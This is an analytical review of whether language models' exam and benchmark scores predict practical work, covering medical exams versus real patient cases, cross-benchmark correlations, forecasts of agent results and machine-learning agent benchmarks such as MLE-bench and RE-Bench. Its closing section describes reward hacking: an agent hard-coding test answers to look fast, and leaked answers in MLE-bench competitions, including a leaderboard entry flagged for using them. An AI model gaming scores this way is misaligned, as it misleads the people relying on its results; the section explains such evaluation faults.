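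The reply works only if scores on different tasks rise and fall together across models. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, tested something close to this with 29 models. They measured how well scores on MMLU questions translated into Nordic and Baltic languages predicted scores on exams originally written in those languages. Large models tend to do well on everything, so they controlled for model size and skill in the language.

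Even after those controls, the translated questions accounted for a further 13% of the variation in scores on a set of Swedish university-entrance and professional licensing exams, but added nothing statistically significant for a set of questions about Swedish people and events. That second set was also the only one without multiple-choice options, so the difference could come from either its content or its format. All of these tests measure knowledge, and they surely resemble each other more than they resemble debugging a training run.

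Exam scores may also stop predicting practical skill once developers start aiming at the exam, which Riemer and Peter compare to cramming. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% in early 2025 to 38.3% about a year later, and they take this to mean only that models got better at that kind of question. But they give no evidence that practical skills stood still, so the rise is consistent with either cramming or general improvement. Telling the two apart would require measuring practical work as well.

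Even if the reply is right, it supports only the claim about ranking, not the claim that a high score shows competence.

### Medical exams and real patients

The closest direct test of the inference comes from medicine. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, with their performance on real patient records from a large academic hospital.

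They matched each exam question to ten patients. If the correct answer was a particular drug or diagnosis, they searched for doctors' notes that included it in the assessment and plan. The models then had to make the corresponding decision for the real patients, without a list of options. The published results cover seven models. I calculated the last column below from the other three, assuming that they all cover the same questions.

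| Model | Exam | Real cases | Real cases, exam question right | Real cases, exam question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Every model did worse on real cases than on the exam. Exam scores also poorly predicted which model would do best on real cases. PMY MedLlama had the highest exam score but was about average on real cases, while Llama 3 was sixth of seven on the exam and first on real cases.

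Across the seven models, the correlation is −0.06, or 0.18 without GPT-4, which often gave no answer when shown real notes. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation "modest", which overstates it. With only seven models, however, the 95% confidence interval around −0.06 runs from roughly −0.78 to 0.73, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction.

The results for individual questions are more favourable to the exam. Alaa's team compares each model's accuracy on cases whose exam question it got right with its accuracy on all cases, and finds the first only slightly higher. This understates the difference, because "all cases" includes the ones whose question the model got right. A fairer comparison is between cases whose question the model got right and cases whose question it got wrong. Biomerge's accuracy is 49% on the first group and 19% on the second. The gap is about as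 large for three other models, but only about three points for GPT-4.

So a model's exam answers could be a decent guide to which cases it will handle well, even though total scores are a poor guide to which model to use. Common diseases may simply be easier both in exams and in hospital, so this needn't mean that the exam measures clinical skill.

The matching was also rough. Two patients can have the same diagnosis and almost nothing else in common, and real notes contain many more medical details than exam questions do, many of them irrelevant. The real cases also came without answer options, which probably accounts for some of the drop, since the models' exam scores fell when the researchers added more options to each question.

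These models are all old now, and nobody seems to have repeated the matched comparison on newer ones. Other studies have looked for the same gap less directly. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks. Leading models scored 84–90% on exam-style tests and 45–69% on tests closer to clinical practice. The review compares different tests with different marking schemes, which may explain some of the gap.

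The newest evidence comes from *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026), which tested ten systems in Chinese, including GPT-5.6-sol, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On 319 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines, every system got between 311 and 318 right. On 365 real laboratory reports, the systems had to work out what was wrong with the patient and what to do about it, and they earned between 18% and 45% of the available marks.

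This is an extreme case of range restriction. Only seven exam questions separate the best system from the worst, so the scores can't predict much about which system will do best on the laboratory reports. The rank correlation is −0.40, which Zhao and colleagues rightly treat as uninformative.

The marking scheme partly explains the low marks on the reports. Many marks required the system to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, though the prompt hadn't asked for one, so a system could reach the right conclusion and still lose those marks. No doctors took the test, so we don't know how many marks a good doctor would earn under the same rules.

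## Do models with higher exam scores do better on practical tasks?

Across models of all ages, those with higher exam scores tend to do better on practical tasks, partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. It is much less clear whether exam scores help to choose between models released around the same time, and the few studies of this question disagree.

No published study appears to have correlated models' scores on machine-learning exams with their scores on machine-learning tasks. The existing evidence covers exams in other subjects, practical tasks in other fields such as software engineering, or both.

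### How closely do benchmark scores agree?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared models' scores on every pair of benchmarks in a set of about fifteen. It used rank correlation, which correlates the models' ranks instead of their scores, to avoid assuming a straight-line relation. That assumption would be wrong for benchmarks close to saturation.

The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 when both were in the same category (maths, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 when they were in different categories. A model's rank on one maths test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another maths test.

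The summary on Epoch's page gives 17 benchmarks, while the description of the method gives 15 and swaps the two medians. Epoch AI's newsletter, *benchmark scores are well correlated*, gives 15 benchmarks and reports a higher median for pairs in the same category, so those figures are probably correct.

Some of the individual correlations are based on very little data, because Epoch required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. If two benchmarks ranked five models at random, their rank correlation would still be 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. Epoch also grouped the benchmarks by subject, not by whether they resemble an exam or a job, so 0.68 isn't the correlation between exams and practical tasks.

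Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) comes closer to separating exam scores from practical performance. Zhu analysed a leaderboard from 6 July 2026 on which one organisation had tested every model in the same way. Eight of its benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The other four resemble paid work, including professional assignments, command-line tasks and customer service. Zhu had complete scores for 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the work-like benchmarks correlated with the others almost as strongly as with one another.

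Epoch warns that correlations like these depend heavily on which models are in the sample. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025. Almost any test would rank those two models the same way. Another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Adding much older models raises a correlation by widening the range of ability, which is the opposite of range restriction.

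### Holding the release date fixed

A partial correlation measures how strongly two variables are related when a third is held fixed. To hold release date fixed, a researcher fits a line to exam scores against release date and records how far each model's score is above or below the line. The researcher does the same for task scores, then correlates the two sets of differences. The partial correlation is positive if models that score above the line on exams also tend to score above the line on tasks.

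The same result comes from a formula. Let *e* be exam score, *t* task score and *d* release date. Then

$$r_{et \cdot d} = \frac{r_{et} - r_{ed}\, r_{td}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ed}^2)(1 - r_{td}^2)}}.$$

Suppose exam and task scores correlate at 0.80, and each correlates at 0.85 with release date. These numbers are invented. The partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.85 \times 0.85}{1 - 0.85^2} = \frac{0.0775}{0.2775} \approx 0.28.$$

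Across all the models, exam scores account for 64% of the variation in task scores. After controlling for release date, they account for only about 8% of the remaining variation, a partial correlation of about 0.28. This result is very sensitive to the correlations used to calculate it. If exam and task scores each correlated with release date at 0.75 instead of 0.85, the partial correlation would be 0.54.

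Correlations fall much less in real data, at least between one exam and another. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) removed the time trend from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, graduate-level science, two levels of mathematics and short programming problems. The average correlation between the benchmarks was then 0.71, down from about 0.87, a baseline implied by the paper's other results. Krakauer gives the earlier average as 0.82, but that figure seems to cover a different set of eight benchmarks. The fall is modest, but all five benchmarks consist of short problems with checkable answers, so this doesn't show that the link between exams and long practical tasks would hold up as well.

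Model size, like release date, can raise the correlation between test scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the apparent general ability in benchmark scores largely reflects model size. Zhu reports that when Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Developers no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used release date instead.

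It isn't obvious that one should hold the date fixed, though. Zhu points out that a later date reflects real improvements in data, algorithms and training, which the adjustment removes along with everything else that changed over time. Someone who wants to know whether next year's models will be better at machine-learning work can reasonably use the ordinary correlation. A manager choosing between two models from the same month needs the partial correlation, because they have the same date.

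A model's release date also helps predict its practical performance, and anyone can look it up, so an exam is worth running only if it predicts better than that. Zhu's results are encouraging. Release timing and scale alone predicted 46% of the variation in the four work-like benchmarks, while a model's average score on the other eleven benchmarks predicted 77%. However, those eleven always included the other three work-like benchmarks. Zhu didn't test how well the remaining eight predict without them, which would be a better test of whether exams predict work.

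### One general capability?

If all these scores rise and fall together, a single number per model might summarise most of them. Principal component analysis can find that number. Given a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, it finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. This is the first principal component. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

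The first component would capture a little more than a twelfth of the variation if the twelve benchmarks were unrelated, and all of it if they measured the same thing perfectly.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component captured about half of the variation in benchmark scores. Every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight, and the weights were similar. GPQA Diamond, an exam of very hard multiple-choice science questions, had the largest weight, 0.30. WeirdML, a practical machine-learning test in which a model writes code to train other models on unusual data, had 0.26. SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real bugs in published software, had 0.23.

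This probably comes closest to a direct answer for machine learning, since scores on an exam (GPQA Diamond) and a practical machine-learning test (WeirdML) both rise with the same component. But it is limited evidence, because the two scores may be only moderately correlated. If each shared half its variation with the component and they had nothing else in common, their correlation would be 0.5, and one would account for only 25% of the variation in the other. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher, because both tests have above-average weights on the component. However, Epoch filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made the models' results look more uniform than they are.

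Other researchers have found that one dimension captures even more of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Zhu's first component captured 79% and Krakauer's 90%. These analyses use fewer benchmarks than Epoch's, and Krakauer's five are quite similar, which may explain some of the difference.

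The general dimension also seems to remain after the adjustment for release date. The share of variation explained by Krakauer's first component dropped from 90% to 77%. Zhu used a related method that counts only the variation that benchmarks share, and the first factor's portion of that variation dropped from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu's estimate of the drop is very uncertain, however, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

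### What a single number misses

The second component in Epoch's analysis is much weaker and hard to distinguish from noise. It has large positive weights on agentic tasks, such as doing office work in a simulated company, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio. It has negative weights on two vision tests and the hardest set of mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness".

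If this component is real, two models can be equal in general capability but differ in how well they act as agents. GPQA Diamond has a large weight on the first component and isn't among the main benchmarks on the second. A high score on it would therefore reveal little about that difference, which matters most to someone who wants an agent to run experiments.

Zhu found mixed evidence that the work-like benchmarks measure something distinct. The four benchmarks did not form a factor of their own under a rule chosen before the analysis, but they all loaded mainly on the same factor when Zhu forced the data into three. Describing each model by three numbers predicted 81% of the variation in the work-like scores, compared with 77% for one number. That improvement is small, and it reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, although those fitted the data less well. Three numbers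 also predicted most of the academic scores better than one did, so the improvement is not specific to practical work.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used much more data, covering over 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks. They compared six theories of how the scores are related. The theory that best predicted held-out answers included a general ability shared by all the benchmarks and a separate ability specific to each one. They also found that as models get larger, their performance can improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another. If even exam-style benchmarks each require a specific ability, debugging a training run probably does too.

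A single exam can mix several abilities too. Paquin and Jain (2026) studied how 1,000 open models answered MMLU's 14,042 test questions in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* They conclude that the total score mainly reflects factual recall rather than reasoning. Two models could therefore have the same MMLU score even though one is better at recall and the other at reasoning. Tracing a six-point drop to its cause probably depends more on reasoning than on recall.

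The general dimension may also be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. A weaker general dimension would make exam scores a worse guide to other abilities now than they were in 2023. But the comparison used eight earlier models and four later ones, and Krakauer acknowledges that four are too few to confirm the change.

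### Deep or contingent?

Epoch suggests two possible reasons why one dimension captures so much. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of the abilities at once.

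Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for over a century. Krakauer describes how Charles Spearman, who first noticed in 1904 that scores on different mental tests are correlated, attributed this to a single "mental energy". Godfrey Thomson replied that the same correlations could arise if each test drew on an overlapping sample of many small abilities. Both accounts predict a large first component, so finding one doesn't show which account is right.

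Exam scores and debugging skill may be correlated because both depend on the same underlying ability. If so, the only legitimate way to raise a model's exam score is to improve that ability, which also helps the model debug. But the correlation may instead be a by-product of developers' priorities. In that case, a developer who aimed only at exams could break it, and results from earlier models would not show in advance that this had become likely.

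AI history has examples that resemble both. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else, which looks contingent. Early language models, trained only to predict the next word, beat specialised systems at many language tasks, which looks deep. Epoch regards the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, because they would need less such data if every skill improved together. But developers might buy that data even if training on one skill did help with others.

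Epoch proposes testing the two views by finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. If the deep view is right, it should, because the underlying ability should help even with tasks that no developer had worked on. If the contingent view is right, the correlation should be weak or absent.

Finding a benchmark of tasks that are unusual for a model is hard because outsiders don't know what developers put in their training data. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when leading models do badly on them. If so, a collection of famous "unusual" tests would contain too many that happen not to follow the general dimension, and would make that dimension look more contingent than it is.

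### Predicting agents' results from short questions

A few studies have directly compared scores on short questions with agents' results. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a combination of MMLU and GPQA scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with agents' success on tasks across 20 models. This correlation is useful, but with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

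*APTBench* (2025), by contrast, found that scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programming problems had weak, mostly negative correlations with scores on SWE-bench Verified, two customer-service benchmarks and a benchmark of command-line tasks. It concludes that general benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a model will do as an agent. A small group of models of similar strength could easily produce a negative correlation by chance, so this is not strong evidence that models with better exam scores are worse agents.

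The best prediction of agents' scores from short questions comes from *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), which selected the questions for that purpose. It started with about 60,000 questions from 19 inexpensive benchmarks and tried to predict 14 models' scores on four agentic benchmarks. For each model, it used the other 13 to find 100 questions whose results correlated with the agentic scores, and to fit a formula that predicted an agentic score from the answers to those questions. It then applied the formula to the model it had left out.

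The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average, and the average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.81. A related formula picked the better of two models 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the 100 questions cost less than 1% as much as running the agents. The models were all fairly recent, so differences in age probably explain less of this result than of Epoch's correlations.

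However, the rank correlation for SWE-bench Verified was only 0.67, and it fell to 0.39 when Song and colleagues removed a step that accounts for noise in the agentic scores. They also tuned some of the method's settings on held-out results, which may make the predictions look slightly more accurate than they would be for a new model. They warn that the questions may no longer predict agentic scores for models that differ from the original 14, such as models trained in a new way.

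The 100 questions are also an unusual exam. To predict performance on SWE-bench Verified, which involves only text, the method relied heavily on visual puzzles and questions about web pages. Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models could already answer the direct coding questions, so those questions did little to distinguish the models. This is good evidence that a test can predict performance on a task without resembling it. But a high score on an ordinary coding exam would have been a poor guide, because nearly all the models had one.

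Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, used tests that fall between exams and practical work. They reasoned that an agent working alone for a long time needs persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and designed small artificial tasks to test each one. Scores on a simple adaptability task, based on research in developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, and three other tasks correlated above 0.8. One of the small tasks takes about ten steps but correlated strongly with tests that take hundreds.

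Those correlations are very high but preliminary. Anyone who tries several small tasks on a few models will probably find at least one task that fits very well by chance. The method's predictions for SWE-bench were correct only within large error bars. If the result holds up, it suggests that tests meant to predict how well agents work should measure how a model behaves over several steps, as well as what it knows.

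### Forecasting agents' results

Predictions are a stricter test when they are made before the results are known. In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast how well agents would do at the beginning of 2026 (*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*). They first fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, to estimate a leading model's rating at a future date. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to convert that rating into a score on a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified. The curve flattens because scores cannot exceed 100%.

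The forecasters made separate forecasts for a simple scaffold and for the best available scaffold. In *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of published results compiled by There's AI For That, the highest score before January 2026 is Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%. The same model scored 77.8% with a simple scaffold, according to Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to pass 90%, scoring 93.9% in April 2026.

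| SWE-bench Verified | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| Score with a simple scaffold, January 2026 | 54% | 77.8% |
| Best score reaches 90% | March 2026 | April 2026 |

The forecasts for the best scaffold were quite accurate, but the forecast for a simple scaffold was about 24 points too low. Different scaffolds may explain part of that error, since Pimpale's stopped an agent after 50 messages. But Pimpale and colleagues also assumed that a better scaffold would continue to make a big difference, and by January the gap between simple and better scaffolds had shrunk to about three points. They had warned that their method ignored models' growing ability to reason at length, so it might be too cautious. By 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% with a simple scaffold, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), and the benchmark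 could no longer distinguish between the best models.

Their forecast for RE-Bench, the set of research-engineering problems, is the most relevant to machine learning. They expected a score of 0.73 in January 2026 and a score of 1, the level of human experts, around December 2026. The 95% interval for reaching expert level ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any result would have been consistent with it.

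None of these forecasts used exam scores, so their accuracy is evidence that progress is steady, not that exams predict practical work. When choosing a method, Pimpale's team also tested how well scores on some benchmarks predict scores on another. Using 38 older models and six benchmarks of short problems, they predicted each benchmark from the first principal component of the others. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for Chatbot Arena ratings, 10.2 for the amount of computing used in training and 14.6 for release date. Scores on other benchmarks were therefore about twice as accurate a predictor as release date, but the test covered only short problems.

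Other forecasters have tried to predict a model's time horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 39 benchmarks into one number. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, publishes time-horizon measurements. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points on the index roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched.

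The technology site Aigazine reports that the index accounted for 92% of the variation in time horizon across models. It also gives Epoch's predictions for three models released within a few weeks of one another in late 2025, all of which METR has since measured.

| Model | Predicted time horizon | Measured time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | about 3.7 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | about 5.9 hours |
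| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | about 4.9 hours |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of the three models on the index but last in METR's measurements, so a buyer who relied on that 92% to choose among them would have picked the wrong one. Three models is a small sample, and the measurements are uncertain. METR's original estimate for Opus 4.5 had a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. Still, we would expect this pattern when a relation is strong across several years of models but much weaker among models of the same age.

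In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant found an even closer fit using Anthropic's own version of the index, which adds the company's internal benchmarks. The index values, which the consultant read off a chart, accounted for over 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The fit predicted that Claude Mythos Preview would complete 5.5-hour tasks 80% of the time, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for that success rate.

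That comparison may understate the prediction's accuracy. According to the follow-up, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, METR had tested an early version of the model, while the index value was for the version Anthropic launched in April. Britain's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. Anthropic then recalculated the index with 11 evaluations instead of 25, which lowered the prediction to 4.6 hours.

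Epoch's index includes practical benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified as well as exams such as GPQA Diamond, so even a perfect fit would not show that exams predict time horizons. Nobody seems to have published the same regression using only the exams.

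## What do automatically scored machine-learning tasks measure?

An exam can substitute for a practical test only if the practical test is sound. Most practical scores that researchers have compared with exam scores come from benchmarks of automatically scored tasks. These tasks resemble machine-learning research and engineering more closely than exams do, but someone else has usually chosen the goal, data and metric before the agent starts. The score also depends on much besides the model's skill.

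Many scored tasks come from Kaggle or copy its format. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) lists five parts of a Kaggle competition: a problem description, the data, a metric, a computer to work on and a required format for the answers. The agent writes a program that trains a model, tests the model on validation data, and revises the program to improve the result. It then submits a file of predictions, which a scoring program compares with answers the agent never saw. The hidden answers matter because an agent that tries a hundred versions and keeps the one with the best validation score has chosen partly on luck, which won't carry over to new data.

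### One Kaggle competition, step by step

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents. In one competition, entrants had to tell icebergs from ships in satellite radar images.

Kaggle never released the answers for its own test images, so the team made a new test set by hiding the labels of 20% of the 1,604 labelled images, or about 321. The agent gets these test images, the remaining labelled images for training, and 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that trains most models. It can check whether its answer file has the right format, but it can't see its score. The rules forbid it from labelling the test images by its own judgement or looking up other people's solutions.

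A sensible agent would set some labelled images aside for validation, train a small image-recognition model, and look at the model's mistakes. It might then flip the images to create more training examples, or average the predictions of several models. In its final file, the agent gives the probability that the object in each test image is an iceberg.

The metric is log loss. If *y* is 1 for an iceberg and 0 for a ship, and *p* is the agent's probability of an iceberg, then over *n* images

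$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right].$$

Lower is better. Answering 0.5 for every image gives ln 2, or about 0.693, and perfect certainty about every right answer gives 0.

The scoring program then finds where the agent's score would have ranked in the original competition. Under Kaggle's medal rules for competitions with more than 1,000 teams, the top 10% get at least a bronze medal and the top 5% at least a silver, while gold goes to the top ten plus one more for every 500 teams. The iceberg competition had 3,330 teams, so bronze went down to 333rd place, silver to 166th and gold to 16th. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists the gold threshold as a log loss of 0.114, which an agent could reach by giving the right answer a probability of 89% every time.

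Medals give only a rough comparison between the agent and people. Human entrants were scored on about 8,400 test images, while the agent is scored on 321. Giving the right answer a probability of only 1% on one image adds 4.6/321, or about 0.014, to the agent's log loss, so a single overconfident guess could lose it the gold medal. Chan and Chowdhury's team checked that sample entries and gold-medal entries scored consistently on the old and new tests, so the comparison is probably fair on average across the 75 competitions, but it is less reliable for any one small competition.

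The agent has to prepare data, write code, debug it, manage long training runs and decide when to stop. It doesn't have to decide whether telling ships from icebergs is worth doing, collect the images, or choose log loss as the measure of success. Chan and Chowdhury's team point out that real AI research often lacks even a clear problem statement.

### Results on MLE-bench

The best agent in the first tests was OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions. It earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of its attempts. About one in six of its attempts produced no valid answer file, although the agent could have checked the format at any time. Agents also ran commands that exhausted the machine's memory, and they rarely considered how long their code would take to run.

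With eight attempts at each competition, o1-preview got at least one medal in 34.1% of them. That is surprisingly few. If every attempt at every competition had an independent 16.9% chance, eight attempts would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.169)^8 \approx 0.77.$$

The large shortfall means that the agent's medals clustered in the same competitions. It could win medals in some fairly reliably and had almost no chance in many others, a difference that the 16.9% average doesn't show.

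Scores have risen quickly since. On the benchmark's official leaderboard, *MLE-Bench*, two agents using Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 61.3% by February 2026. A third entry had 77.8%, but the leaderboard marks it as having used leaked test answers. In November 2026, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported medals in 70.7% of the competitions with 24 hours per competition and 76.0% with 48 hours. Each figure comes from a single run, and they differ by four competitions.

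Only nine people had earned medals in more than 75 Kaggle competitions when the benchmark appeared, so a medal rate above 70% across such varied subjects is impressive. However, an agent in 2026 can use methods and pretrained models newer than the medal thresholds, some of which are more than ten years old. The results show that agents can now do most of these tasks to a high standard, but not that they would beat today's best entrants in a new contest.

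Medals are also a coarse measure. *MLE-World* (2026) compared several versions of an agent on 17 competitions, and one competition with a small leaderboard accounted for 17 of the 31 gold medals. Which of two versions looked better also depended on the measure, since one won gold twice as often as the other but had a lower average position on the human leaderboards and produced fewer valid answers.

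### Research engineering, replication and new methods

RE-Bench is closer to the work of an AI company than most Kaggle contests are. METR built the benchmark's seven research-engineering problems. One is to make a training script run faster without changing its output. For most of the problems, the agent gets a program that scores its work as it goes.

The human comparison is unusually good. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. In METR's first results, from 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents at 32 hours. The 32-hour figure is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, so nobody worked on a problem for 32 hours.

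METR later turned these scores into passes and failures for its work on time horizons. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the pass mark on six of the problems is the average score of experts who worked for about eight hours. The experts could use AI tools, which may have raised the bar. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives success rates calculated from METR's records:

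| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

By this standard, RE-Bench was nearly saturated for at least one model in early 2026. The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex is hard to explain, because both were leading models of about the same age. Either RE-Bench measures something that separates them sharply, or METR's runs suited one much better than the other. Anyone testing whether exams predict RE-Bench scores would need to know which explanation is correct.

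*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the research process. Agents must reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference without the original code. For each paper, they must work out what was done, write the code, run the experiments and supply a script that repeats them on a fresh machine. Each paper's authors helped write its marking scheme, and the schemes contain 8,316 criteria in total.

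Some PaperBench criteria cover whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper. Each is pass or fail, and the final score is a weighted average, so an agent can get a decent score without successfully replicating the paper. As an invented example, suppose the code counts for 50% of the marks, running it for 20% and matching results for 30%. An agent that writes all the code correctly, runs half of it and matches no results would score 60%.

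The best model in the first main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. o1 wrote a lot of code in the first hour and then barely improved, while the people started slowly and overtook it after about a day. Later scores are hard to compare with these because the conditions have changed. For example, *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) gave its agents 24 hours instead of 12 and a different GPU.

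Starace and colleagues also made a cheaper version that grades only the code, without running it. On that version o1 scored 43.4%, against 24.4% on the full test with the same scaffold, and its two sets of scores correlated at only 0.48. The code-only scores therefore account for less than a quarter of the variation in full replication scores. Exam answers are even further removed from a working experiment, which suggests that exam scores alone would predict replication poorly.

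Other benchmarks require an agent to improve a method instead of reproducing one. MLRC-Bench uses seven research competitions from machine-learning conferences. The agent starts with working code, changes the method, chooses its best version on development data and is then scored on a hidden test. The score is the agent's improvement over the starting code as a percentage of a top human entry's improvement, and it can be negative. In the first tests, in 2025, the best agent scored only 9.3%.

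The agents' ideas in MLRC-Bench were also rated for novelty, and Zhang and Zhou's team report a correlation of −0.06 between those ratings and how well the ideas worked. A novel idea can be worth having even if it fails, but the novelty ratings were no guide to performance, which is a warning against judging research by how it reads.

In PostTrainBench, the agent has ten hours on one powerful GPU to train a language model to do well on a given test. The model has previously learned only to predict text, and the agent must find or create the training data itself. Rank and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in 2026, reported an average score of 23.2% for models trained by the best agent, compared with 51.1% for the versions trained by the models' own developers, who had far more time and computing power. Chen and colleagues have since equalled the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's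 coding agent, running on Opus 4.7, with a system that uses the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash to write the code. MLS-Bench has 140 tasks of this general kind in 12 domains, and in each one the agent must improve a method.

These benchmarks remove different parts of the job:

| Benchmark | Given to the agent | Left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Question, clean data, metric | Choosing, training and checking a model |
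| RE-Bench | Problem and, usually, a running score | Finding a better solution before time runs out |
| PaperBench | Method and expected results | All the code and experiments |
| MLRC-Bench | Research problem and working code | A better method |
| PostTrainBench | Model and target test | Training data and training method |

Of the five benchmarks, PaperBench leaves the most engineering to the agent, but its outcome is the least uncertain because the paper being replicated states what the experiments should find. An engineer investigating a six-point drop in a model's score has no known result to work towards. None of the five benchmarks measures whether an agent can choose a question worth answering, which requires a different kind of test.

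### Cheating and leaked answers

Reward hacking means raising a score by methods that don't achieve what the score was meant to measure. For instance, an agent told to speed up a program could store the answers to the test inputs and print them without calculating anything, which would make the program look extremely fast but leave it useless.

Some MLE-bench competitions accidentally reveal the answers in their data. In one, the task is to predict which people who asked strangers online for a free pizza got one, and the data includes a field for the giver's username, which gives away the outcome. The official leaderboard's list of known faults includes four competitions with leaks like this. They make up 5.3% of the benchmark's 75 competitions, so these leaks alone can raise an agent's medal rate by at most about five percentage points, which is enough to change the order of the leading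 agents.

People may have exploited the pizza leak too. The original gold threshold was 0.979 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, which seems too high for predicting whether strangers will be generous. An honest agent could therefore score lower than a cheating one and miss a medal because it didn't use the leak.

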